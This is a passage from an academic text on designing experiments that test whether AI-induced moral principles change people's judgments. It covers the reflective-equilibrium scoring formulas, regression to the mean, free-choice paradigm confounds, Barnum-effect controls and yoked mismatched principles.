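None of these scores balances coherence against faithfulness. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, put both into one formula, as part of a model of reflective equilibrium that a computer can run. Their model begins with a fixed list of N questions about a topic, each with a sentence and its negation as possible answers. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. A theory is a consistent set of principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The model has three desiderata, each with a top score of 1:

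account = 1 − (a / N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1) / c)²

faithfulness = 1 − (f / N)²

Account measures how well the theory agrees with the person's commitments. The total a adds 1 for every commitment the theory contradicts, 1 for every commitment that doesn't follow from it, and 0.3 for every sentence that follows from it but that the person has not accepted. Systematicity is higher for theories that derive many sentences from few principles. Here p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content. Faithfulness compares the person's present commitments with her starting ones, and f adds 1 for every starting commitment that she now denies or has dropped, but nothing for new sentences she accepts.

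Because the misfit is squared, each additional contradicted commitment lowers account by more than the one before. With ten questions, the first lowers it by 0.01 and the fourth by 0.07.

The overall score, Z, is a weighted sum:

Z = (wA × account) + (wS × systematicity) + (wF × faithfulness)

The three weights add up to 1, and Beisbart and colleagues used 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their examples. A simulated person picks the theory that gives the highest Z with her present commitments, then picks the commitments that give the highest Z with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. Z never falls during this process, and the process always stops. The result counts as a reflective equilibrium if its theory and commitments are consistent with each other and no other combination has a higher Z. In 500 simulations with random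 starting commitments, the process reached the highest possible Z 95 percent of the time.

Several views can tie for the highest score. In one of their examples, a simulated person accepts five sentences. One principle accounts for three of them and contradicts a fourth, and a rival principle does equally well with a different three. The program chooses between them at random, and either choice leads to an equilibrium in which the person gives up two of her five starting commitments. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled whole communities and found that members had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria, even though each member reached one individually.

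The faithfulness measure also misses new opinions that a person adopts during the feedback loop. Suppose Ana's topic contains 14 lies, ten that she has judged and four that she hasn't, and that she considers the harm rule without changing any verdict. The rule contradicts two of her verdicts and implies four that she has not accepted, so a is 2 + (4 × 0.3) = 3.2 and account is 0.948. If she now accepts the rule's verdicts on the four new lies, account rises to 0.980 and faithfulness stays at 1. Her score improves because she accepted four new opinions, and the formula has no term for where they came from. Beisbart and colleagues had a good reason for this, since they wanted people to be able to extend their views to new questions. An experimenter who wants to detect influence has to measure those extensions separately, for instance by comparing them with held-out verdicts that the person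 gave before the loop, or with the model's own opinions.

### Ana's routes to a perfect fit

Ana can reach a perfect fit by changing the two verdicts that conflict with the harm rule. She can also keep all ten verdicts and add clauses to the rule on small courtesies and patients' consent, or add only the consent clause and change her verdict on the dinner guest. Finally, suppose the extracting model would itself judge every lie on the list wrong, and Ana comes to agree during the loop. She then replaces the harm rule with "every lie is wrong" and changes four verdicts.

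| Where Ana ends up | Matches with her final rule | Starting verdicts kept | Held-out verdicts matched (given before the loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rule, nothing revised | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 4 |
| Harm rule, two verdicts changed | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 4 |
| Harm rule with one added clause, one verdict changed | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 4 |
| Harm rule with two added clauses, no verdict changed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
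| Every lie is wrong, four verdicts changed | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 4 |

All four revisions have the same fit score, but they differ in how well they match Ana's starting verdicts and her held-out verdicts. The model's outlook, "every lie is wrong", comes last on both. The rule with two added clauses does best on the held-out cases only if a lie told to arrange a surprise party counts as a small courtesy. Experimenters should leave that decision to people who don't know how Ana answered. If Ana had judged the four held-out cases again after adopting the model's outlook, she would presumably have condemned all four lies, and the outlook would have matched four of her verdicts instead of one.

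How the formula ranks the outcomes depends on its weights. To keep the arithmetic short, the next table counts only the ten case verdicts, both as the list of questions and as the content of each rule, and treats every added clause as another principle. One column uses the weights that Beisbart and colleagues chose, and the other swaps the weight on systematicity with the weight on faithfulness.

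| Where Ana ends up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z, favouring simple theories | Z, favouring starting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rule, nothing revised | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Harm rule, two verdicts changed | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.978 |
| One added clause, one verdict changed | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Two added clauses, no verdict changed | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.996 |
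| Every lie is wrong, four verdicts changed | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.984 | 0.912 |

With the weights that favour simple theories, Ana's best option is to change two verdicts, and adopting the model's whole outlook scores higher than keeping every verdict and repairing the rule. With the weights that favour her starting verdicts, repairing the rule comes first and adopting the model's outlook comes last by a wide margin. Beisbart and colleagues discuss several ways of setting the weights, including leaving them to the person, and don't choose between them. An experimenter who reports only Z has therefore decided how much people ought to change their minds. Reporting the three parts separately avoids making that decision, and fixing any weights before collecting the data at least prevents the experimenter from choosing them to get a welcome result.

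Ana may also hold some verdicts more firmly than others. She might be 95 percent sure that the lie to the attacker was acceptable and only 40 percent sure about the dinner guest, yet the formula applies the same penalty for giving up either. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add. Experimenters could ask for confidence ratings before the loop and use them as the weights. Rawls suggested discarding hesitant judgments instead, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that counts against this. A person with far-right commitments may feel only a faint pull towards equality, and if she discards her hesitant judgments, she loses the ones that might have changed her view. Low weights seem safer than exclusion, since they make a doubtful verdict easy to revise while still taking it into account.

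### Coherence around an arbitrary starting point

A person's answers can be consistent with each other even if something irrelevant set their overall level. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. For the keyboard, those whose digits fell in the highest fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet the digits had almost no effect on the order of the prices. More than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

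In a second experiment, 132 people listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant, high-pitched noise. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine rounds with real money, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and their prices rose with its length in about the same proportion. The gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds, even though people kept hearing the noise.

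Each participant's prices formed a sensible pattern. Ariely and colleagues point out that even perfect transitivity would not show that a person knew what the noise was worth to her, because people may just remember their earlier choices and make later ones agree with them.

Some moral judgments, like prices for strange noises, seem to form on the spot, though Ana probably has firmer views about hiding a neighbour from an attacker than about the value of a keyboard. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) found that people's moral judgments can fully reverse from one task to another, and concluded that people sometimes construct them in the moment, as they do consumer preferences. Ana's judgments about the dinner guest and the surgeon may have formed this way.

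Suppose Ana goes through the loop twice, each time with no memory of the other. The model shows her the harm rule once and the agreement rule once, and each time she changes the two verdicts that conflict with the rule. Both times she ends with ten matches out of ten and keeps eight of her starting verdicts, and the formula gives both results the same Z. But she reaches opposite verdicts on the guest and the attacker, and if she applies her new rule to the four held-out cases, she will also reach opposite verdicts on three of them. Her count of matches, her transitivity and the stability of her verdicts under rewording could be perfect both times, but her confidence ratings and her earlier held-out verdicts would both favour the harm rule.

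Even if Ana sees both rules, the one she sees first might still shape her view. In another of the noise experiments, 44 people heard three different sounds and considered a price for each, either 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order or the reverse. By the third sound, everyone had considered the same three prices. Those who had started at 90 cents still demanded about 63 cents for it, though they had just considered 10 cents, and those who had started at 10 cents demanded about 45, though they had just considered 90. If moral principles work similarly, a person who reads two rival rules will tend to base her view on the first, so experimenters who show both will need to randomize the order.

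## Comparing with people who reflect without AI

After the feedback loop, Ana's verdicts can fit the harm rule better than before even if reading the rule had no effect on her. Suppose she has always followed the rule, but she breaks it by mistake in one case out of ten, and makes a new set of random slips each time someone asks. An experimenter asks her about 100 lies, shows her nothing, and asks about the same 100 again. On average, her answers will look like this:

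| First answer | Second answer follows the rule | Second answer breaks the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Breaks the rule | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Nine of Ana's ten violations have disappeared without any feedback, but she has also made nine new slips, so she still breaks the rule ten times in 100. In the feedback loop nobody would notice the new slips, because the model points out only the ten conflicts and not the other 90 verdicts. If Ana reconsiders just those ten, her matches rise from 90 to 99, yet she would still break the rule in about 10 of the next 100 cases.

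On her actual list of ten lies, the harm rule conflicts with two verdicts. If both were slips, there is an 81 percent chance that both would disappear if someone asked her again. Even if the experimenter repeated all ten questions, she would match the rule nine times on average, up from eight, because she happened to start with more slips than usual. This is regression to the mean, in which people with an unusually low score tend to score closer to their own average the next time. Experimenters who recruit only people with many conflicts, perhaps because they seem to have the most to gain, will see a rise for the same reason.

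Another bias works in the opposite direction. The extracting model chooses a principle that fits the first answers, including the slips. People don't repeat all their slips, so they may match the principle less often if they answer every question again. The net bias depends on how the experimenter selects people and cases, so experimenters can't simply subtract a standard correction.

A slip rate of 10 percent is realistic, if a little high. At that rate, Ana would change 18 of her 100 answers, which is the upper end of the range that *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reported for controversial scenarios. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about the same life-and-death dilemmas twice, roughly a week apart, and 14 percent of the ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale. Some of those people may have had good reasons to change their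 minds.

Some of Ana's conflicts may also be real exceptions. If she believes that polite lies are acceptable, she will excuse the dinner guest again nine times out of ten. Suppose 100 people each have one conflict with their induced principle, and half of these are slips and half are real exceptions. If an experimenter asks them again without feedback, 50 conflicts will disappear, 45 of them slips and 5 of them exceptions. If 70 conflicts disappear in a similar group that goes through the feedback loop, the loop accounts for 20 of them. An experimenter who only compared answers before and after the loop would attribute all 70 to it.

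### The same problem in studies of choice

Psychologists spent half a century on a version of this problem. In the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rank a set of objects, choose between two they ranked close together, and rank the whole set again. The chosen object usually moves up and the rejected one down. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like, because people want their preferences to match their actions.

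Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the same pattern can appear even when nobody's preferences change. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and a choice gives further information. If John ranks one print above another and then chooses the lower-ranked one, he probably liked it more than his ranking suggested, so it will tend to rise when he ranks the prints again.

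One of their examples is an earlier study in which four-year-olds chose one sticker, A, over another they had rated equally, B, and then chose between B and a third sticker, C, with the same rating. Only 37 percent chose B over C. The researchers had expected 50 percent if preferences stayed the same, and concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. But a child who is not exactly indifferent has one of six possible orders of preference, and choosing A over B leaves only ABC, ACB and CAB. B ranks above C only in the first, so about a third of the children should choose B even if their preferences never change.

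Chen and Risen changed the order of the steps to measure how much of the effect came from choosing. Eighty students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half chose before the second ranking and half chose after it. Chen and Risen added the number of places the chosen print rose to the number of places the rejected print fell. This total averaged 2.20 places for students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The choice could not have caused the movement in the second group, because those students had not yet chosen when they ranked the prints again.

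In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose, so the choice mattered more. The averages were 1.94 and 0.94 places, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across the two experiments, between about half and four-fifths of the apparent effect was present in people who had not yet chosen.

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that noise always produces this pattern. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the proof does not hold in general. They built a model that satisfies all of Chen and Risen's assumptions, in which people have fixed preferences but noise can lower the chosen object's rating. They could prove the original claim only for objects that start with equal ratings. But they agreed that the paradigm is flawed, because an experiment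 designed to detect changing preferences should find no change in people whose preferences are fixed.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, demonstrated the flaw with a computer simulation. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences and added random noise to their ratings and choices. Ratings of chosen objects still rose, and ratings of rejected ones fell. They also combined four experiments that dealt with the problem and found a standardised difference of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier summary of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found a difference of 0.40. Choosing seems to change preferences, but by much less than the uncorrected experiments suggested.

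In the feedback loop, participants also make a free choice when they decide whether to accept the induced principle. Suppose that, among the 100 people with one conflict each, those whose conflict was a slip accept the principle and those with a real exception reject it. Even if the principle has no effect on anyone, 90 percent of the conflicts among those who accept it will disappear. An experimenter who leaves out the people who rejected it, on the grounds that the loop didn't work for them, would compare this 90 percent with 50 percent in a group that only answered again, and would wrongly credit the principle with a 40-point benefit.

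The simplest remedy is to count everyone, whether or not they accepted the principle. To study only the people who accepted it, experimenters can copy Chen and Risen's reordering. They have the comparison group judge the cases twice before showing each person their induced principle and asking whether they accept it. They can then compare the people who accepted in one group with those who accepted in the other. The question should come soon after the second round because, as Izuma and Murayama point out, a long gap may change how noisy people's choices are.

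### Four comparison groups

Asking people the same questions again measures noise in their answers, but the feedback loop also gives them time to think, a rule to test and steps to follow. Experimenters can add these one at a time to comparison groups that don't use AI.

| What the group does between its first and last answers | What it has in common with the loop | What could still make the loop's effect larger |
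|---|---|---|
| Answers again, with nothing in between | slips and repeated questions | time to think, having a rule, reading the model's text |
| Thinks about the same cases for the same time | the above, plus time to think | having a rule, being shown conflicts, reading the model's text |
| Writes a principle and checks it against each verdict | the above, plus having a rule and looking for conflicts | guidance, the model's choice of rule, its wording and authority |
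| Works through a fixed list of neutral questions, including a request to write a principle | the above, plus guidance through set steps | the model's choice of rule, its wording and authority |

Every study needs the group that only answers again, because no other group measures noise alone. But it is a weak comparison for a claim about AI. If the loop does better than this group, the reason might be that its users spent ten more minutes on the cases.

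A comparison group that reflects without AI controls for the extra time, provided its members spend it reflecting. Participants kept waiting on a web page for ten minutes may check their phones instead. Asking them to write notes would show whether they were thinking, but it would also lead them to put their reasons into words, which can itself change moral judgments.

People who write their own principle go through something close to the loop without a model. Ana might write "I don't mind lies that make people's lives easier", notice that this would excuse the student with the late essay, and revise the rule or the verdict. Some people will find this hard. *Reasons or Rationalisations* reports an experiment on moral dumbfounding, in which people maintain a moral judgment without being able to give a reason for it. Few participants consistently stated, endorsed and applied a principle about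 harm. If people using the loop do better than people who write their own principle, the model may have put into words something they already believed but could not state, or it may have supplied a rule they did not hold. Comparing the two groups cannot show which happened.

The fixed list makes the comparison fairer because everyone gets the same questions, whatever they answered earlier. Ana might have to write down a rule that explains her verdicts, mark the verdicts it doesn't fit, think of a case where the rule would give a bad result, and decide what to change. An example of this kind of comparison group is the one that wrote alone in the trial that Nepal and colleagues analysed.

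Neutral questions are difficult to write. "Who was harmed?" directs attention to harm, which would make Ana's answers fit the harm rule better even without any AI. "Did anyone break a promise?" would favour a different rule. Experimenters can ask one group to write questions without seeing the induced principles, and a second group to check whether the questions favour any of those principles.

### What reflection does to moral judgments

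*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) provides evidence that the instructions matter. In three experiments, some participants thought about reasons that would justify their answers to moral dilemmas, and others relied on their intuitions. The third experiment added a group who took a moment to think about their intuitions, which made it possible to separate thinking about reasons from thinking in general.

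Each person judged 48 dilemmas, made from 12 situations in four versions. The versions varied in whether an action did more good or more harm, and in whether a moral norm forbade or required it. The researchers analysed the answers with the CNI model, a statistical model that estimates three quantities between 0 and 1. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes C as sensitivity to consequences, N as sensitivity to moral norms, and I as a general preference for doing nothing.

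The model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person answers according to consequences. If not, with probability N, she answers according to the norm. If neither decides the matter, she chooses inaction with probability I. For an action that a norm forbids but that does more good than harm, such as killing one person to save several, the probability that she accepts it is:

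P(accept) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Across the three experiments, participants who did not think about reasons had a C of 0.26, an N of 0.56 and an I of 0.54. The formula gives 0.26 + (0.74 × 0.44 × 0.46) = 0.41, which matches the 41 percent of such actions they accepted. Thinking about reasons raised N to 0.61 and left C and I unchanged, so the predicted figure fell to 39 percent. That drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference in N was clear (a standardised difference of 0.31) because the model also uses the versions in which a norm requires the action.

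The groups spent about the same time on the dilemmas, so what people thought about seems to have mattered more than how long they thought. People who thought about their intuitions did not differ reliably from those who just relied on them. Asking a comparison group to "think carefully" may therefore give a different baseline from asking it for reasons. Participants who thought about reasons also expected to have to explain their answers later, and Ng and colleagues suggest they may have moved towards answers that other people approve of, which would be social pressure without any AI involved.

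Unlike Ana, none of these participants revised an earlier answer. Participants in Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues' *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018) were in a situation closer to hers. They chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then examined reasons for the option they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or both. According to Ng and colleagues, reading the reasons rarely changed anyone's decision, even when all the reasons supported the rejected option.

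Once people have answered, reflection may therefore change their answers little beyond ordinary wavering. If most conflicts disappeared in the feedback loop, extra thinking would probably not be the reason. But the participants in Stanley's study read arguments about one dilemma at a time, and nobody showed them that their verdicts conflicted with one another. A comparison group that looks for such conflicts on its own might change more.

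### A chatbot that only asks questions

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. One group worked without AI, a second could open a chatbot if they wanted, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering each question. A fourth group also had to use the chatbot, but BIT had instructed it to ask questions that would help people think and not to give answers. The trial covered four common errors in everyday decisions and two versions of the trolley problem, one about switching the train to a track where it will kill one person instead of five and one about shoving a large man in front of it.

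Without AI, 85 percent of people accepted switching the train, and the share who accepted the shove was about 71 percentage points lower. The gap was about 14 points smaller in the group with the reflective chatbot. BIT suggests that the chatbot led people to notice what the two cases had in common and so judge them more consistently.

The trial gives limited support for that explanation. BIT's regression seems to compare people who saw the shove first with people who saw the switch first. If so, the smaller gap is between two groups of people and doesn't show that any individual became more consistent. They would also have answered before seeing the other case, so they couldn't have compared the two. Judging by the estimates, the gap shrank mainly because more people accepted the shove, about 27 percent with AI compared with 14 percent without. As with the Divert and Drop cases, people may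 also have a principled reason to treat the two differently, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean their judgments are more coherent.

The group without AI also did less work. Its median completion time was just under 6 minutes, compared with nearly 10 in the reflective group, and no group thought alone for 10 minutes. The longer task led more people to quit. Of those who started without AI, 94 percent finished, compared with only 65 percent of those who started with the reflective chatbot. People who quit differed from those who stayed, for instance in age and income. BIT therefore calculated a worst case by removing answers from the groups with fewer dropouts, choosing those whose removal would distort the comparison most. In that case, some results, including the one for the trolley problem, could shrink substantially or reverse.

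At the end, BIT removed the chatbot and gave everyone new versions of two of the everyday problems, but did not repeat the moral cases. The groups did not differ significantly on these problems, so any benefit did not carry over even a few minutes later. The groups did differ in how often people reported using a search engine or other outside help. Anyone in the comparison group who uses a chatbot in another window is not reflecting without AI, so experimenters should ask about outside help or run the study in a laboratory.

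### Discussion with a hidden AI teammate

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, measured people's decisions before and after a discussion, which BIT did not do. They asked 217 university students whether a self-driving car that cannot save both its passenger and pedestrians should be programmed to sacrifice the passenger, sacrifice the pedestrians or choose at random. The students decided alone, discussed the question by text for ten minutes in groups of three, and decided alone again. In 31 groups, all three members were human. In the other 62, the third member was a GPT-5 agent that did not reveal it was an AI. The agent was supportive and sought agreement in 29 of these groups, and questioned the others' ideas in 33.

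After the discussion, 20.5 percent of the students changed their decision. The statistical model estimated the chance of changing at 21 percent with the supportive AI, 30 percent with the contrarian one and 17 percent in the all-human groups. Without the all-human groups, researchers might have attributed the whole 21 percent to the supportive AI. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but the estimates were imprecise. The 95 percent interval ran from 15 to 51 percent for the contrarian AI and from 7 to 34 percent for the all-human groups, so the experiment could have missed a large effect. Students who had first chosen the random option were the most likely to change, regardless of group, perhaps because they had been least certain.

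The supportive AI did affect the discussion. Students in groups with this AI backed their claims with reasons or stated the limits of those claims in 86 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent in the all-human groups. This measures how people argued, and someone can argue well for a decision that conflicts with her other judgments.

Students in the all-human groups heard from two other people, who could persuade them just as an AI could, while students in the other groups heard from one person and one AI. The 17 percent rate of change without AI therefore includes the effects of human influence, ordinary wavering and further thought. The experiment had no group that thought alone or simply answered again. Jin and colleagues used only one dilemma, so they could record whether a student changed her mind, but not whether her new decision fitted her other moral judgments better than the old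 one.

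## Showing people principles that are not theirs

People who reflect without AI never read anything a language model wrote about them. If they change less than people in the feedback loop, the induced principle may have helped because it fitted the reader, or people may just respond to a clear, confident sentence about themselves. Showing people mismatched principles, or principles that don't summarise their judgments, can separate these explanations. Psychologists have known since the 1940s why such controls matter.

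### The Barnum effect

Bertram Forer, a psychologist, met a nightclub graphologist who claimed that his handwriting readings were scientific because his clients agreed with them. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes how he then tried something similar on his own class. Thirty-nine students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself".

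The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Thirty-four gave it a 4 or a 5, and the average was about 4.3. They marked an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that a person's agreement cannot validate a description unless the description also distinguishes that person from other people.

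Psychologists later named this the Barnum effect. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, point out that people who accept such statements aren't necessarily gullible, because many of the statements are true of nearly everyone. In one study they review, participants compared a generic profile with one based on their own test scores and one based on the reverse of those scores. They rated the generic profile as the most accurate and the least specific to them. So asking Ana whether a principle describes her is different from asking whether it describes her better than it describes other people.

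Another study in the same review is more troubling for the feedback loop. People read an astrological profile that described them as high or low in dominance and liking for change, then answered a personality questionnaire. Those who read the "high" profile rated themselves higher on these traits. An induced principle might likewise change the later verdicts that seem to confirm it.

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, found that people also believe invented predictions from an AI. Their 238 participants answered questions about astrology and personality, played a simulated investment game, and read predictions about their future investing. The researchers had made up all the predictions but attributed them to an AI, astrology or personality psychology. Their statistical model estimated a validity rating of 5.1 out of 7 for favourable AI predictions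 in its reference group. Astrological predictions scored 0.66 points lower, and predictions from personality psychology scored about the same as those from the AI. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones.

Nobody in that experiment read a genuine prediction, so it does not show how much higher people would have rated a real analysis. Yun and colleagues made that comparison, and people rated answers drawn from their own chats only about one point higher on a six-point scale than answers based on random values.

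Newer evidence comes mostly from what people post online. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) reports that about 61 percent of the social media posts it covers were positive about AI fortunetelling, often praising its accuracy. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes similar praise, including claims that the chatbot DeepSeek is "scarily" accurate, to the Barnum effect and to people posting about striking successes but not dull failures. Neither source has a comparison group, so neither can show how much of the praise a generic prediction would have received.

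### Four ways to make a principle that is not the reader's

Experimenters can make the control principle in several ways. Subtracting the control group's results from those of people who read their own principle removes something different in each case.

| Control | How experimenters make it | What the subtraction removes |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched principle | Take the principle that the model induced from another participant's judgments | the effect of reading a principle in this model's style, with its usual leanings |
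| Randomly drawn principle | Draw one from a list that the model wrote without seeing anyone's judgments | the effect of having some moral rule to apply |
| Generic principle | Write one that nearly everybody would accept | the effect of feeling that the AI has understood one's view |
| Principle from shuffled judgments | Deal out the person's own verdicts among the cases at random, then let the model induce a principle | the effect of what the model writes when it knows only the cases and how often the person condemns |

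The strictest form of the mismatched control uses yoking, in which one participant receives the exact material that the model made for another. For example, Ana reads a rule about harm that the model inferred from her verdicts, and Ben, who is in the control group, reads the same rule. Since every principle appears once in each group, the texts match in length, tone and moral content, and the groups differ only in how well the principles fit the people reading them.

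The list of conflicts is harder to yoke. The model tells Ana that she excused the dinner guest, but if Ben condemned the guest, the same message would be false for him and he would notice. Experimenters therefore have to show Ben Ana's principle but list the conflicts between it and his own verdicts. They also need to collect everyone's judgments before anyone reads a principle, and make all groups wait equally long. In a study with several rounds, Ana's second principle would reflect revisions that Ben never made. A single round avoids this problem.

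Experimenters can truthfully describe the principle to both groups in the same words, for example by saying that a language model wrote it from one participant's answers. An experiment that told Ben the principle summarises his own answers would instead test what people do when they have a false belief about its source.

Drawing a principle at random from a list lets experimenters control the range of views shown, since the list can include positions that few participants hold. The model that produces the induced principles should also write the list, because otherwise the two sets may differ in style.

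A generic principle, such as "You value honesty, but you know that circumstances matter", conflicts with none of Ana's verdicts and so gives her no reason to revise them. It is therefore a useful control for ratings such as "this principle describes me", but a weak control for changes in verdicts.

To shuffle Ana's judgments, a computer keeps her six "wrong" and four "not wrong" verdicts but assigns them to the ten lies at random. There are 210 ways to choose which four lies she excuses. On average, a shuffled list matches her real one on 5.2 of the ten cases. But 25 of the 210 lists, about 12 percent, differ from hers on at most two verdicts, so experimenters should discard those and shuffle again.

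A shuffled list of verdicts may condemn the lie to the attacker and excuse the seller of the car with failing brakes, and no short, sensible rule will fit such verdicts. The model may then write a strange rule or fall back on its own idea of when lying is wrong. Researchers can use the second response to learn the model's default principles. But a strange rule causes problems in a control group, because people may reject it just for being strange.

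### Strangers often agree

Suppose Ben excused only the lie to the armed attacker. The model infers the rule "a lie is wrong unless it protects someone from an attacker" from his ten verdicts, and the rule fits all of them. Ben is much stricter than Ana, yet his rule also fits seven of her ten verdicts, only one fewer than her own principle does. Six of the seven are lies that both of them condemned, as most people probably would.

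Strangers also agree on many well-known dilemmas. In the Behavioural Insights Team's trial, 85 percent of people working without AI accepted switching the train. Two of these people picked at random would have given the same verdict about 75 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). So a principle from a randomly chosen partner is often a fairly good summary of the reader's own judgments.

Suppose unaided reflection raises coherence by 2 points on the experimenters' scale. Reading any principle adds 1 more point, through deference or a demand effect, and a principle that fits the reader adds another 4. People who read their own principle then gain 7 points, and people who read one that truly does not fit gain 3.

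Now suppose that 70 percent of participants hold one moral view and 30 percent hold another, and that a principle from anyone with the same view fits as well as one's own. A random partner shares the reader's view with probability s = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The mismatched group therefore gains 3 + (0.58 × 4) = 5.32 points on average, and the measured effect of fit shrinks:

measured effect of fit = (1 − s) × true effect of fit

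| | No partner shares the reader's view | Random partners, views split 70–30 | Random partners, views split 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the partner shares the reader's view | 0 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Own principle minus mismatched principle | 4.00 | 1.68 | 0.72 |
| Mismatched principle minus unaided reflection | 1.00 | 3.32 | 4.28 |

The number of participants needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of its size. The experiment needs nearly 6 times as many people to detect the effect of fit with a 70–30 split, and about 31 times as many with a 90–10 split.

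Overlap between participants shrinks the measured effect of fit and widens the gap between the mismatched and unaided groups by the same amount. That gap comes closest to measuring influence, so overlap can make a helpful loop look manipulative. With a 70–30 split, researchers would attribute two-thirds of the loop's 5-point advantage over unaided reflection to reading a principle from an AI, regardless of whose principle it was. The true share is one-fifth. Real participants overlap to varying degrees, as Ben's seven matches show, but partial overlap distorts the results in the same direction.

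Experimenters can reduce the overlap by running a pilot study and choosing cases that divide people. If half the participants condemn each lie, and their verdicts on different lies are unrelated, two strangers will agree on only five of ten on average. This adds noise, because people change their answers more often on controversial cases.

Another option is to choose partners whose principles match few of the reader's verdicts. But if 90 percent of participants share a view, the experimenters would have to give all of them principles from the other 10 percent, and the two groups would no longer read the same texts. A very distant partner's principle also starts to resemble the opposite of the reader's own, and people may resist it instead of ignoring it.

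It seems better to keep the partners random and record how well each principle fits its reader. By chance, one person might receive a principle that matches six of their verdicts, while another person with identical verdicts receives one that matches nine. Researchers can compare many such people to see how the outcome changes as fit improves, and estimate what would happen with a principle that fits badly. They should compare only people with similar verdicts, because someone with common views will receive well-fitting principles more often than someone with unusual views.

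### Matching length, tone, strength and agreement

Strict yoking balances the texts automatically, but with other controls, experimenters have to match them deliberately, especially in tone. Dickson and Kelly report that people accept favourable profiles more readily than unfavourable ones, and Lee and colleagues found the same for predictions. If Ana's own principle begins "You put kindness first" and the control begins "You let people get away with lying", her preference for the first may only show that she likes praise. Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by having the model write rules about actions instead of descriptions of the reader. They can also ask people who don't know which principle is which to rate how flattering each one sounds.

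Length may matter too. One researcher in Dickson and Kelly's review noticed that people tended to prefer shorter sketches, and a longer principle has room for more exceptions, so it can fit more verdicts. A word limit helps with both problems. Everyone should see the same introduction to the principle, because in several experiments people rated an identical profile as more accurate when they believed it was written specifically for them than when they believed it was generally true of people.

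A principle is stronger if it commits the reader to more. "A lie is usually wrong" conflicts with almost no verdicts, whereas "every lie is wrong" conflicts with four of Ana's. Experimenters can measure strength by counting the cases each principle settles, and choose control principles that settle about as many as the person's own.

Whether to match a control on agreement with the reader's judgments depends on the question. If experimenters give Ana a stranger's principle that, like the agreement rule, fits eight of her verdicts, they can learn whether a principle from her own judgments works better than one from elsewhere that fits equally well. They can't learn how much fitting well matters, because both principles fit well. If they leave agreement unmatched, they measure the whole effect of fit, but readers of poorly fitting principles see more conflicts and so have more chances to change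 a verdict.

Even if everyone saw exactly two conflicts, the kinds of conflict would differ between groups. Ana's own principle summarises most of her verdicts, so the exceptions to it are more likely to be slips, which people often correct when simply asked again. A stranger's principle is more likely to conflict with her firm convictions. The own-principle group could therefore appear to benefit more even if nobody learned anything. Scoring every group on held-out cases instead of the conflicts they have just seen avoids this bias.

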